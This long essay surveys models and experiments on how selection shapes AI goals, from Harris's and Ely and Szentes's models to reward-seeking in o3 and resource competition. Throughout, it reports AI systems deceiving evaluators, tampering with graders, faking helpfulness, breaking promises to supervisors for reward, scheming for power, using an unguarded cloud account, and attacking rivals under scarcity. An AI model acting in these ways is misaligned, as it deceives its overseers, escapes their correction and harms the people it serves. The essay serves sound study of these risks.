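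None of this guarantees that fitness rises. In Harris's simplest counterexample, the tree has a single line because each program designs exactly one kind of successor. Fitness could halve with each generation, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on towards zero. Selection does not help because every program in a given generation is the same, so the variance in the Price equation is zero and the whole change comes from transmission. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards a better design.

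He then adds a condition he calls η-locking (η is the Greek letter eta), which prevents this. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

Suppose that value is 10 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of the offspring of an unlocked program with a fitness of 10 are locked, so the unlocked part of the population multiplies by at most 9 a generation. Once a program with a fitness of 9.6 appears, its locked copies multiply by 9.6 and outgrow every unlocked line. The same argument works for 9.9, 9.99 and so on.

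A weaker condition is that every program has at least probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Average fitness can then keep rising and falling, and Harris proves only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, or 1 in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, a large part of the population can be useless at any time, even with locking. This can happen if new programs keep appearing that are so fit they outgrow everything before them, while most of their own offspring are useless.

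### Human benefit and deception

High fitness is good for people only if people reward traits that benefit them. Harris assumes that a program's expected benefit to people depends on its fitness. If the relationship is smooth and the benefit has upper and lower limits, locking makes the average benefit converge to the level that goes with the highest fitness, which may not be a good level. For example, if people give the most computing power to the systems that finish the most tasks, and the fastest systems are careless, people end up with careless systems.

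If there is no limit to the harm a single system can do, expected benefit can be catastrophically low even as average fitness approaches its maximum. For example, if one in a million systems does a billion times as much harm as an ordinary system does good, the total harm is about a thousand times the total good.

Harris also models deception as a separate source of fitness. Suppose design A has a capability of 8 and a deception score of 0, while design B has 7 and 3. Evaluators cannot tell capability from deception, so they give computing power in proportion to the sum, which is 8 for A and 10 for B. If copies are exact, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25, each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, B reaches half in ln(99)/ln(1.25), or about 21 generations.

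| Generation | B's share | Average score | Average capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 8.02 | 7.99 |
| 10 | 9% | 8.17 | 7.91 |
| 21 | 52% | 9.05 | 7.48 |
| 41 | 99% | 9.98 | 7.01 |

The average score rises every generation, as Fisher's theorem requires, while capability falls. Evaluators who looked only at scores would think the systems were improving. Just to make the two designs grow equally fast, evaluators would have to detect two thirds of B's deception.

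The loss of capability need not be permanent. Harris assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a design with a capability of 8 and a deception score of 3 can eventually appear. It scores 11 and gains on B by 10% a generation, so its share grows from 1% to half in about 48 generations. Harris proves that with locking and a limit on fitness, capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values. But if a system can become more deceptive only by becoming less capable, this design may never appear, and the loss of capability would last.

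Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though he accepts that systems might still find ways to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Deceiving an automated grader may therefore be no less rewarding than deceiving a human one.

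In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, a faster search is more dangerous, because generating more variants only brings the agents to that behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves.

Harsher penalties can also backfire. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution compares systems that help people, systems that openly serve themselves and systems that spend resources to look helpful. Evaluators misjudge the first two kinds 10% of the time and cut the reproduction of any system they judge selfish. In one case, a 10% cut is too small to deter open selfishness, and a 30% cut favours real helpfulness. A 90% cut favours systems that fake it, because mistaken penalties badly hurt helpful systems and fakers avoid penalties altogether.

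### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models selection in a market economy. Each firm runs one machine and chooses how much electricity to give it. The machine's software divides the output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that built it. People own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

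In the efficient economy, each machine builds one replacement for itself and spends the rest of its output on goods. To be optimally aligned, a machine must produce goods at the efficient level and build only machines that are optimally aligned too. A machine that serves people perfectly but builds slightly greedier successors is therefore not optimally aligned.

Suppose that H million machines share the electricity and together produce 4H/(H + 1) million units of output each period, and that replacing a machine takes one unit:

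| Machines (millions) | Total output | Used to replace machines | Goods for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with 1 million machines. Now a copying error creates a machine that builds 1.05 machines a period instead of 1. It still makes 0.95 units of goods, so its owner may notice little difference, but its line grows by 5% a period. If the line starts as 1 machine in 1,000, it makes up half of all machines after about 142 periods. A variant that builds even more machines a period could then spread in the same way.

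With 3 million machines, each gets so little electricity that it can only just replace itself, and a greedier machine has no spare output to turn into extra copies. Total output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy, but people get none of it, even though they still own all the firms and electricity.

Market prices can prevent this if buyers understand each machine's software perfectly, because they will refuse to pay for greedy machines. A firm that runs a greedy machine then cannot recover the cost of the machine's electricity by selling its copies, so the firm gives it less electricity and the line dies out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, greedy ones get as much electricity as the others and spread.

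The main theorem covers the cases in between, where buyers see how many machines each machine built, but with some error. However small the error, people get nothing in the only stable outcome, because as a distortion gets smaller, the chance of detecting it shrinks faster than the advantage it brings.

For example, suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. Readings for normal machines then fall between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that builds 1.01 copies gives a reading above that range only about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever this happens, its lineage still multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005. A machine that builds 1.02 copies exceeds the range about 2% of the time, so its lineage multiplies by 1.02 × 0.98, which is just under 1, and doesn't grow.

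Better monitoring still slows the spread of the fastest-growing line. With the same harsh treatment of suspicious machines, that line needs about 1,400 generations in this example to go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 138,000. The theorem identifies which outcomes resist small invasions, but not how long an invasion takes, and whether premise 5 holds could depend on that time.

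These noisy readings are the model's closest equivalent to Cowen's contracts, because buyers pay according to a measured result. But the machines' software is fixed, so they do not respond to pay as a worker would. Prices can only affect which machines get electricity.

### How well the models fit AI development in 2026

Harris assumes that AI systems design their own successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Most of the work therefore did not yet fit the assumption. Anthropic had reported earlier, according to The Decoder, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's products and internal systems in mid-2026, but that no AI system had yet designed its successor entirely on its own.

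*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) may describe current practice better. It treats the whole research operation as the system that improves, including the evaluation, training and deployment of new models. A better model speeds up research only after a delay, and some of the potential gain may be lost.

Part of Harris's locking condition is easy to meet, because a developer can store a model and copy it exactly. But the condition also requires people to keep giving those copies the same computing power, and developers usually withdraw old models and change their tests. His tree doesn't allow designs to merge, although engineers routinely combine ideas from many systems.

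Ely and Szentes assume that nobody can rewrite the machines' software. Today a developer installs each copy of an AI model from a master version, so an error in one copy does not pass to the next. The feedback loop in Ely and Szentes's model would be more realistic if AI systems trained the master versions and passed on their own distortions.

Both models support a modified form of premise 1, in which the line that grows fastest over many generations comes to dominate, though it may not be the fastest-growing line now. They provide less support for premise 2. Harris measures fitness by the computing power people allot, so more computing power means more copies by definition. Ely and Szentes's greedy machines win without taking extra electricity, because they turn more of their output into copies.

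The models assume premise 3 instead of testing it. Harris's model cannot test premise 4 because it has no human population that could lose resources. In Ely and Szentes's model, people do lose their goods, because machines use the output to build more machines, although people still control the electricity. Their theorem gives premise 5 some support, because market prices alone do not stop this process. But the people in the model cannot pass laws, pool their information or repair the software.

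### Interaction and the loss of human control

Harris leaves out communication and strategic behaviour among AI systems, and both he and Ely and Szentes keep people in control of essential resources. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control. He simulated 100 farms run by AI agents that grow barley or hops and must trade to make beer. Each agent then divides its beer between supplying people and expanding its farm. A language model makes every decision by following the agent's constitution, a short list of written principles.

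Each round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. The agents that invest most in expansion are the most likely to get the new farms, which inherit their constitutions. The language model also revises every constitution each round, so the principles can drift. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for 100 rounds with each of four starting constitutions:

| Starting rule | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people |
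| --- | --- | --- |
| Send at least half to people | 14% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse to trade with agents that do not promise to share | 22% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse agents that are not selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 |
| Relax these rules when average sharing falls below 40% | 33% | 4,334 |

Refusing to trade with selfish agents slows the decline, but it also wastes crops. About a quarter of trades fail under the third rule, so people get hardly more beer than under the second rule. Sharing under the first three rules falls to about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

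A simpler mathematical version shows why strict enforcement is fragile. If enforcers send half their output to people and trade only with one another, selfish agents grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population. The fourth rule lasts longer because agents that follow it give up less when they are outnumbered.

In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, people keep some influence because AI systems need their help after failures. A system can use part of its resources to help people or use everything to copy itself. Occasionally a failure hits a whole line of systems at once, and people restore the lines that have been helpful, so helping people slows a line's copying but lets it recover from such failures.

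If people always identify helpful systems correctly and no system can restore itself, selection favours helpfulness in a share of cases equal to the probability of a failure divided by the cost of helping. If failures occur in 2% of generations and the cost is 10%, the share is 20%. The share falls to zero once systems can do about a fifth as much restoration for themselves as people do for them.

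Strict human control can make AI systems more helpful than this, but the effect fades after control ends. Suppose people then help all systems equally, fully helpful systems use 5% of their resources to help people, and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation. The ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its former level within one human generation.

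If people continue to favour helpful AI systems, helpfulness can decline slowly enough to mislead them. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. In all three, AI systems still acted helpfully at least 87% of the time one human generation after control ended, although selection was pushing the rates towards 48%, 38% and 20%.

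## What selection does and does not settle about AI goals

Lo and Zhao's simulations track how often AI systems help people, but not why. One system might help because that is its goal, another to get good ratings, and a third to stay in use until it can do something else. If people copy systems for their behaviour, all three can spread equally well, but they may act very differently once nobody is checking.

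People arguing about selection and AI goals often confuse three things: the behaviour that leads people to copy a system, the goal (if any) that produces that behaviour, and selfishness in the sense Hendrycks borrows from biology, which requires no goal. Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wing markings deceive predators by mimicry. The genes for the markings spread because they fool predators, but the moth doesn't know what its wings look like.

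### One behaviour, three motives

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent might want to do what the user asked, or it might want high scores from the grader. It might also want long-term power, and expect to gain some if the company releases it.

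If the task is to fix a bug, and the tests check the fix properly, all three motives lead the agent to fix the bug. The score is the same each time, so training cannot favour one motive over another. The motives come apart only in other situations:

| Situation | Helpful agent | Score-seeking agent | Power-seeking agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tests are sound | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
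| A faulty test rewards a wrong answer | Gives the right answer and loses points | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer |
| Developers credibly offer a high score for sabotage, to see which agents accept | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses, so that developers don't retrain it |
| After release, the agent finds a password to an unguarded cloud account | Leaves it alone | Has no clear reason to use it | Uses it if that seems safe |

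Suppose helpfulness starts with 90% of the influence over the agent's behaviour, score-seeking with 9% and power-seeking with 1%. Faulty tests affect 2% of tasks, and each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average score, which is 0.98 for helpfulness and 1 for the others. After about 109 rounds, helpfulness has lost its majority. But score-seeking is still exactly nine times as influential as power-seeking, because the two scored the same in training. If the company had repaired the faulty tests at the start, the shares would have stayed at 90%, 9% and 1%.

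### The behavioural selection model

This way of reasoning about training follows Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that affect its actions. A pattern gains or loses influence according to the behaviour it causes. A motivation is a pattern that promotes actions predicted to lead to a particular result. They use the word only to predict behaviour, and don't claim that anything in the network resembles a human desire.

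Their prediction combines a pattern's fitness, which is how far its behaviour causes it to gain influence, with its prior, which is how likely it was before selection began. They compare this to Bayesian inference, where evidence updates a starting probability. In the example above, the scores are the evidence and the 90–9–1 split is the prior. If two motives lead to the same scores, the prior determines which is more likely.

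In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motivation are as fit as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence. The score-seeking agent is one.
- Schemers want some later consequence of gaining influence. The power-seeking agent is one, and its final goal could be almost anything, such as a world full of paperclips.
- Kludges are bundles of narrow motives or habits that together earn full reward, for instance one habit for each kind of grader.

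Helpfulness is not on the list because it lowers the score wherever the reward is flawed. It can still persist if training stops early or if it was already strong when training began.

A motive's fitness can also depend on the system's abilities. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that wants a high reward number in its log files. As long as the only way to get one is to pass the tests, this motive is as fit as any other. Once the agent learns to edit the log files directly, it no longer needs to pass the tests, and training stops reinforcing the motive. So a developer could not infer a motive's fitness in a strong system from its fitness in a weak one.

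The priors favour different motives. Far more long-term goals are possible than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out how reward serves its goal, so training that favours quick answers may disfavour it. Kludges are fast but leave a system without guidance in new situations. The developer's intended motives may be more likely from the start if training text describes them often and clearly. No one has a reliable way to weigh these considerations against each other, so the model is more useful for explaining why several outcomes are possible than for forecasting one.

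The simplest version leaves out that developers also test models and change their training before release. These steps remove some of the advantage of score-seekers that accept an open offer to commit sabotage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds score-seeking plausible should also take similar motivations seriously, because their risks differ. For example, an AI system that wants influence for its own sake would refuse the offer, as a schemer would. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the simplest version also leaves out reflection, which is a more basic omission. An AI system that thinks about its own motives might revise them, and its final goals would then depend partly on that reflection.

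### What happened with humans

Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. Selection produced drives such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for children, which led to descendants in the conditions those ancestors lived in. Contraception lets people satisfy some of these drives without having children. Many people now choose to have few or none, and in South Korea women have fewer than one child on average.

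A drive that came from selection does not have to lead to conflict over resources. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but many can now satisfy their hunger cheaply, as Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out. The post suggests that developers could likewise satisfy AI systems' unintended preferences when these take few resources to satisfy, so that the systems have less reason to get around human control.

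The human case is weaker evidence about the long run. Suppose 1% of women average three children, the rest average 1.5, and daughters perfectly inherit the tendency. The ratio of large-family to small-family women then doubles each generation, and the large-family women become a majority after about seven generations, or 200 years. Real family size is much less heritable, so the change would be slower. But AI systems that produced a new generation every day would go through seven generations in a week. How long they could keep goals that selection disfavors would depend on how faithfully they passed those goals on.

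### Whether AI systems have goals in the relevant sense

Boudry thinks fears about AI domination mix two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, while programmed systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context. A chess program, for example, defends its king in every game but does nothing to make sure another game starts. Boudry cites the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects even a superintelligent AI to wait for input if people designed it to.

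A reader of Boudry's essay objects that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this duration is growing quickly. Newer evidence strengthens the objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To finish such a task, an agent must keep pursuing its goal through many obstacles. But it may have no interest in anything after the task ends, so completing a long task does not require the kind of drive Boudry has in mind.

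The dispute is partly about how much the word "goal" should imply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that talking about AI drives is justified because it helps predict what the systems do. Séb Krier of Google questions whether capable AI must be a unified agent with its own drives. Mallen and Shlegeris's model doesn't depend on that assumption, because a motive in it can be as simple as a preference for closing brackets. An agent also doesn't need a sense of self to break a promise for a higher score. Boudry's distinction is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will hoard resources as animals do, but harmful behaviour can come from much narrower goals.

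Boudry again makes an exception for feral systems, but he suggests they might need millions of rounds of selection to develop drives like an animal's.

### Constraints that cost something

Hendrycks thinks selection narrows the range of goals more than this. In his example, one company forbids its agents to break the law and another tells them not to get caught. The example is about side-constraints, rules that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. Removing a constraint never takes away an option, so an agent that chooses well can do at least as well without it, provided others treat the agent the same way.

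Whether an unconstrained agent does better than one that refuses to lie depends on the penalties. Suppose a sales agent can win a contract worth 10 by lying, and exposure costs 30. If customers discover one lie in five, the expected cost is 6, so lying is profitable. If they discover two in five, the expected cost is 12, and an unconstrained agent that understands the odds tells the truth. Both agents then behave the same way, so selection favors neither until the chance of exposure falls enough to make lying profitable.

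Constraints can help an AI agent compete if customers can verify them, because people may prefer an agent that cannot cheat. In Chassang's simulation, agents that refused to trade with selfish partners slowed the loss of sharing but did not stop it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where misconduct gives an agent an advantage and outsiders rarely see it.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AI systems to seek resources even without evolution. According to AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, instrumentally convergent goals are intermediate goals, such as knowledge, power and resources, that are useful in a wide range of settings. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips could both use more money and computing power. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea before today's language models existed.

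Many different goals can lead an agent to the same first step. Suppose an agent can either choose one final outcome now or first acquire a resource that lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that it needs the resource to get what it wants. If the resource opens up 99 outcomes, the chance is 99 in 100. This result doesn't depend on selection, because the agent need not have copies, rivals or ancestors.

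But the result depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of anything it has to wait for by a factor g. The best of three random values averages 0.75, so the share of agents that go for the resource is 0.75g. That is 75% when g is 1, 37.5% when g is 0.5, and 7.5% when g is 0.1. If AI systems are as short-sighted as Boudry describes, the argument hardly applies to them.

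The argument also assumes that acquiring the resource is easy and safe. An agent that expects people to shut it down for taking money may leave the money alone. Developers also do not draw goals at random. They might train a system to dislike taking resources for itself, although nobody can guarantee the training will hold in new situations.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals lead to taking resources. If it is right, a population under selection for taking resources could contain all of those goals at once. An observer could then predict the population's behaviour fairly well and still know little about any system's final goals.

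### Which behaviours spread during training

Trainers can now apply the equations of evolution to reinforcement learning quite directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose trainers used a method that compares several attempts at the same task with one another. They borrowed from population genetics to forecast how common a behaviour would become:

gain in log-weight per batch = κη × π × Ā

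Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, and Ā is how much better those attempts score than the rest of their group, on a standardised scale. The term κη is a constant of the training recipe, which the trainers estimated from a single run.

If the constant is 1, a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.05 per batch. One that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gains 0.01. The common behaviour spreads five times as fast, even though the rare one scores better. A behaviour that never appears gains nothing, however well it would have scored. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such effects as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. These dynamics help explain why, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, many models probably finish training without using tricks that would have raised their scores.

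The Beam trainers found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its later behaviour, though some behaviours became much more or less common. Adding each behaviour's advantage made the forecasts more accurate. The same equation implies that average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of scores within a group, so selection stops once every attempt scores the same. This closely resembles Fisher's theorem, in which average fitness rises with the variance.

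Selection in this sense acts on behaviours inside one model, so it differs from the spread of a popular system through the market.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups. They aim to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

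The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and simple arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose a company runs 1,000 batches of training, divided equally among its environments. In each environment, 10% of attempts use a habit that works only there, and 1% use reward-seeking, which works in all of them. Both earn the same advantage. With two environments, a habit gets 500 batches and gains 50 units, while reward-seeking gets all 1,000 and gains 10. With 100 environments, each habit gets ten batches and gains 1 unit, and reward-seeking still gains 10. (The sum ignores the way a behaviour speeds up as it becomes common.)

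Reward-seeking is ahead in this example once there are more than ten environments. If it started ten times rarer, it would need more than 100. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can also make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking. Variety thus works against kludges of narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself favour helpfulness over reward-seeking, since both can apply in every environment.

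### Reward-seeking over one training run

All of this is hard to test because a model whose goal is to please its grader looks helpful whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite.

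They did this with invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if the claims were true. A claim in the model's instructions would have been less useful, because a capable model might recognise it as a test. One copy of each version learned, for example, that the grader liked a compact way of writing lists in code and that users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is a subtraction:

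grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it

If one copy used the compact style 70% of the time and the other 40%, the grader gap would be 30 percentage points. Without the opposing authority, a model might adopt the style because it believed users wanted it too.

The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the training run. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, or either of them against a fictional EU law. So training had not simply made the model more willing to follow any authority it read about.

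Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish the task without it.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

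The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so 87% was close to its normal rate. The effect of believing that honesty earned reward changed the most. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the model was honest.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports checks on models whose tendencies the researchers had some reason to know in advance. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on coding tasks for reward. The grader gap was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

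The results come from a model without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves. The method may also stop working on future models that can detect that the documents are false. The rise may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

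The o3 experiment is evidence that training can strengthen a motive by selecting among behaviours within a model. The motive probably came partly from human text. A reader of the study suggests that the model had already learned about tests and examiners earlier in training, and that reinforcement learning strengthened those ideas where they helped it score. The experiment did not involve evolution among AI systems or a desire for resources. Late in training, the model may have no goal beyond getting a good grade on its current task.

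### Competing for customers and for energy

Markets can also supply the reward. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. The audiences judged the texts, and training made the models write more like the winners.

| Aim | Gain in success | What rose with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
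| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. The audience's choices drove the change, which counts against the view that customers will select for good conduct. But the audiences were simulated, and they could not catch a liar later and refuse to deal with it again, as real customers sometimes do. The audiences selected among pieces of writing, and training then made the models more likely to write like the winners. This does not show that the models wanted to deceive anyone, because a model that had only learned which phrases win would produce the same text.

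In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami looked for self-preservation in agents run by language models. They put the agents into a version of Sugarscape, a simulated society in which agents gather food on a grid. Each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, attack others or reproduce, and nobody instructed it to survive.

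When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. All complied when the route was safe, but only 33% did when it crossed a deadly poison zone.

The language models had these tendencies from the start rather than acquiring them through a long process of selection in the simulation, although the agents' competition for energy makes the study look like the closest match to the replicator argument. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to patterns the models learned from their training text. Human writing is full of characters who fight over food and avoid poison, and a world with energy, death and attacks resembles many games and stories. The study is therefore evidence of imitation. Still, selection can only spread behaviour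 that some agent tries, and if such agents ever copied themselves in the real world, it would have this behaviour to act on from the first generation.

### Whether the needs of machines override designed goals

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, has a more sweeping argument, which Remmelt Ellen has explained in a series of posts. They call it substrate-needs convergence. It concerns AI that can maintain and reproduce itself without people, and it runs roughly as follows:

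1. Such an AI consists of physical parts, including chips, power plants, mines and factories.
2. These parts affect their surroundings in more ways than any control system can track.
3. Some of the untracked effects help the parts to last or multiply, so parts with those effects become more common.
4. Machines need different conditions from living things.
5. Over time, the machines change the environment to suit themselves, and humans can no longer live in it.

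The argument applies whatever the AI's goals are. Even a system with perfectly friendly goals has hardware, and selection could act on the hardware's side effects. The argument also applies to a single AI system with no rivals, because Landry and Ellen treat the system's parts as a population.

Machines and people need different conditions, but this would make the planet hostile to people only if the machines' conditions spread beyond the places that contain them. Manufacturers melt silicon at about 1,400°C, and electronics last longer without the oxygen and water that people depend on. Yet a furnace at that temperature can stand in a building where people work.

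One critic points out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that a population of machines would not decide as one, just as an invasive species in Australia could not agree to move to another island. Some machines would stay, and selection would favour them because leaving takes a lot of resources. This reply holds for machines that nobody coordinates, but it is less convincing for a single system that can inspect its parts and replace those that disobey.

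The critic also asks why parents can toilet-train a child if nobody could ever get a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answers that children depend on their parents and evolved to listen to them, whereas a self-sufficient AI would not depend on people. This explains why obedience would not arise by itself, but it does not show that engineers could never design an obedient system, or that such a system could not stay obedient.

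Much depends on step 2 and on whether correction can keep up with selection. Suppose a harmful variant of some component multiplies 2% faster per generation than the normal kind. If inspectors remove 5% of its copies each generation, its numbers relative to the normal kind are multiplied by 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, and it dies out. If they remove only 1%, the factor is about 1.01 and it spreads. Landry and Ellen have good reason to worry about effects that inspectors don't know to look for. The distortions that escaped in Ely and Szentes's economy were also the small ones. But the conclusion that humans cannot survive requires such effects to escape correction, accumulate and be lethal, and the argument does not establish that all three must happen.

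A long-run tendency does not make an outcome certain, even over unlimited time. A constant 1% chance of irreversible failure per century would make failure almost certain eventually, but if the chance started at 1% and halved every century as controls improved, the total chance would stay below 2% forever. The argument therefore requires a reason why controls cannot improve in this way, and the difference in needs between machines and people does not provide one.

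## Whether humans and AI systems compete for the same resources

Landry and Ellen treat the different needs of machines and people as a danger. In ecology, however, different needs usually make it easier for two populations to coexist, because neither uses up what the other needs. Premise 4 is that AI systems need the resources that humans need and can take more of them, so the premise depends on how far those needs overlap.

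### Gause's experiments

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food. Each species did well alone, but when he put them in the same flask, one kept growing while the other died out. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi uses this experiment to argue that AI systems could displace humans without wanting anything.

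Biologists call the general rule competitive exclusion. Two populations cannot coexist indefinitely under constant conditions if the same single resource limits both. (The R* rule adds which one survives, namely the one that can persist on less of the resource.)

The condition that competitors depend on the same single resource matters a great deal. In a later experiment, Gause paired one of his species with a third, and both survived. One fed mainly on bacteria floating in the liquid, and the other on yeast that had sunk to the bottom. Each was less numerous than it would have been alone, but neither could starve the other.

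Humans and data centres can both persist if each runs into a limit of its own before using up what the other needs. As a made-up example, suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people without data centres, and each data centre takes the land, water and power that would have supported 10,000 people. With 100,000 data centres there is room for 9 billion people, and with a million there is room for none. But if a shortage of chips holds the number of data centres at 200,000, there is always room for 8 billion people.

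Bardi's examples show how hard it is to judge in advance whether two species will compete for the same resources. About 50,000 years ago at least five human species existed, and he thinks the others disappeared because they lived too much as our ancestors did. Chimpanzees survived, he says, because humans had no interest in living in trees. Yet people have taken much of the chimpanzees' forest for farming and logging, even though they don't want the chimpanzees' food or way of life.

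### What each side needs

AI systems do not eat, but the equipment that runs them needs several things that people also use:

| Resource | Use by people | Use by AI systems | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | Survival | None | Only through the land, water and energy that farming takes |
| Land | Farms, homes, roads | Data centres, power plants, mines | Greatest on flat, sunny land near power lines |
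| Water | Drinking, washing, irrigation | Cooling, power plants, chip factories | Mostly local, because water is expensive to move |
| Electricity | Homes, transport, work | All computing | Direct |
| Minerals | Buildings, vehicles, wiring | Chips, solar panels, batteries | Direct |
| Chips | Phones, cars, medical equipment | All computing | Direct where the same factories supply both |

People and machines therefore need many of the same resources, but they differ in which ones they can replace. A data centre can run on power from a desert or a nuclear plant, while people need food, which still takes a lot of land to produce.

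None of these resources currently limits population in most countries, since people have small families mainly by choice. Competition with AI would first affect what people can afford.

### How much electricity AI uses

The best figures are for electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The IEA puts world use at 28,600 TWh in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. AI's share is smaller still, because some of that 1.7% went to streaming, cloud storage and other ordinary computing.

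But their electricity use is growing fast. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Its newer *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments carry out their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

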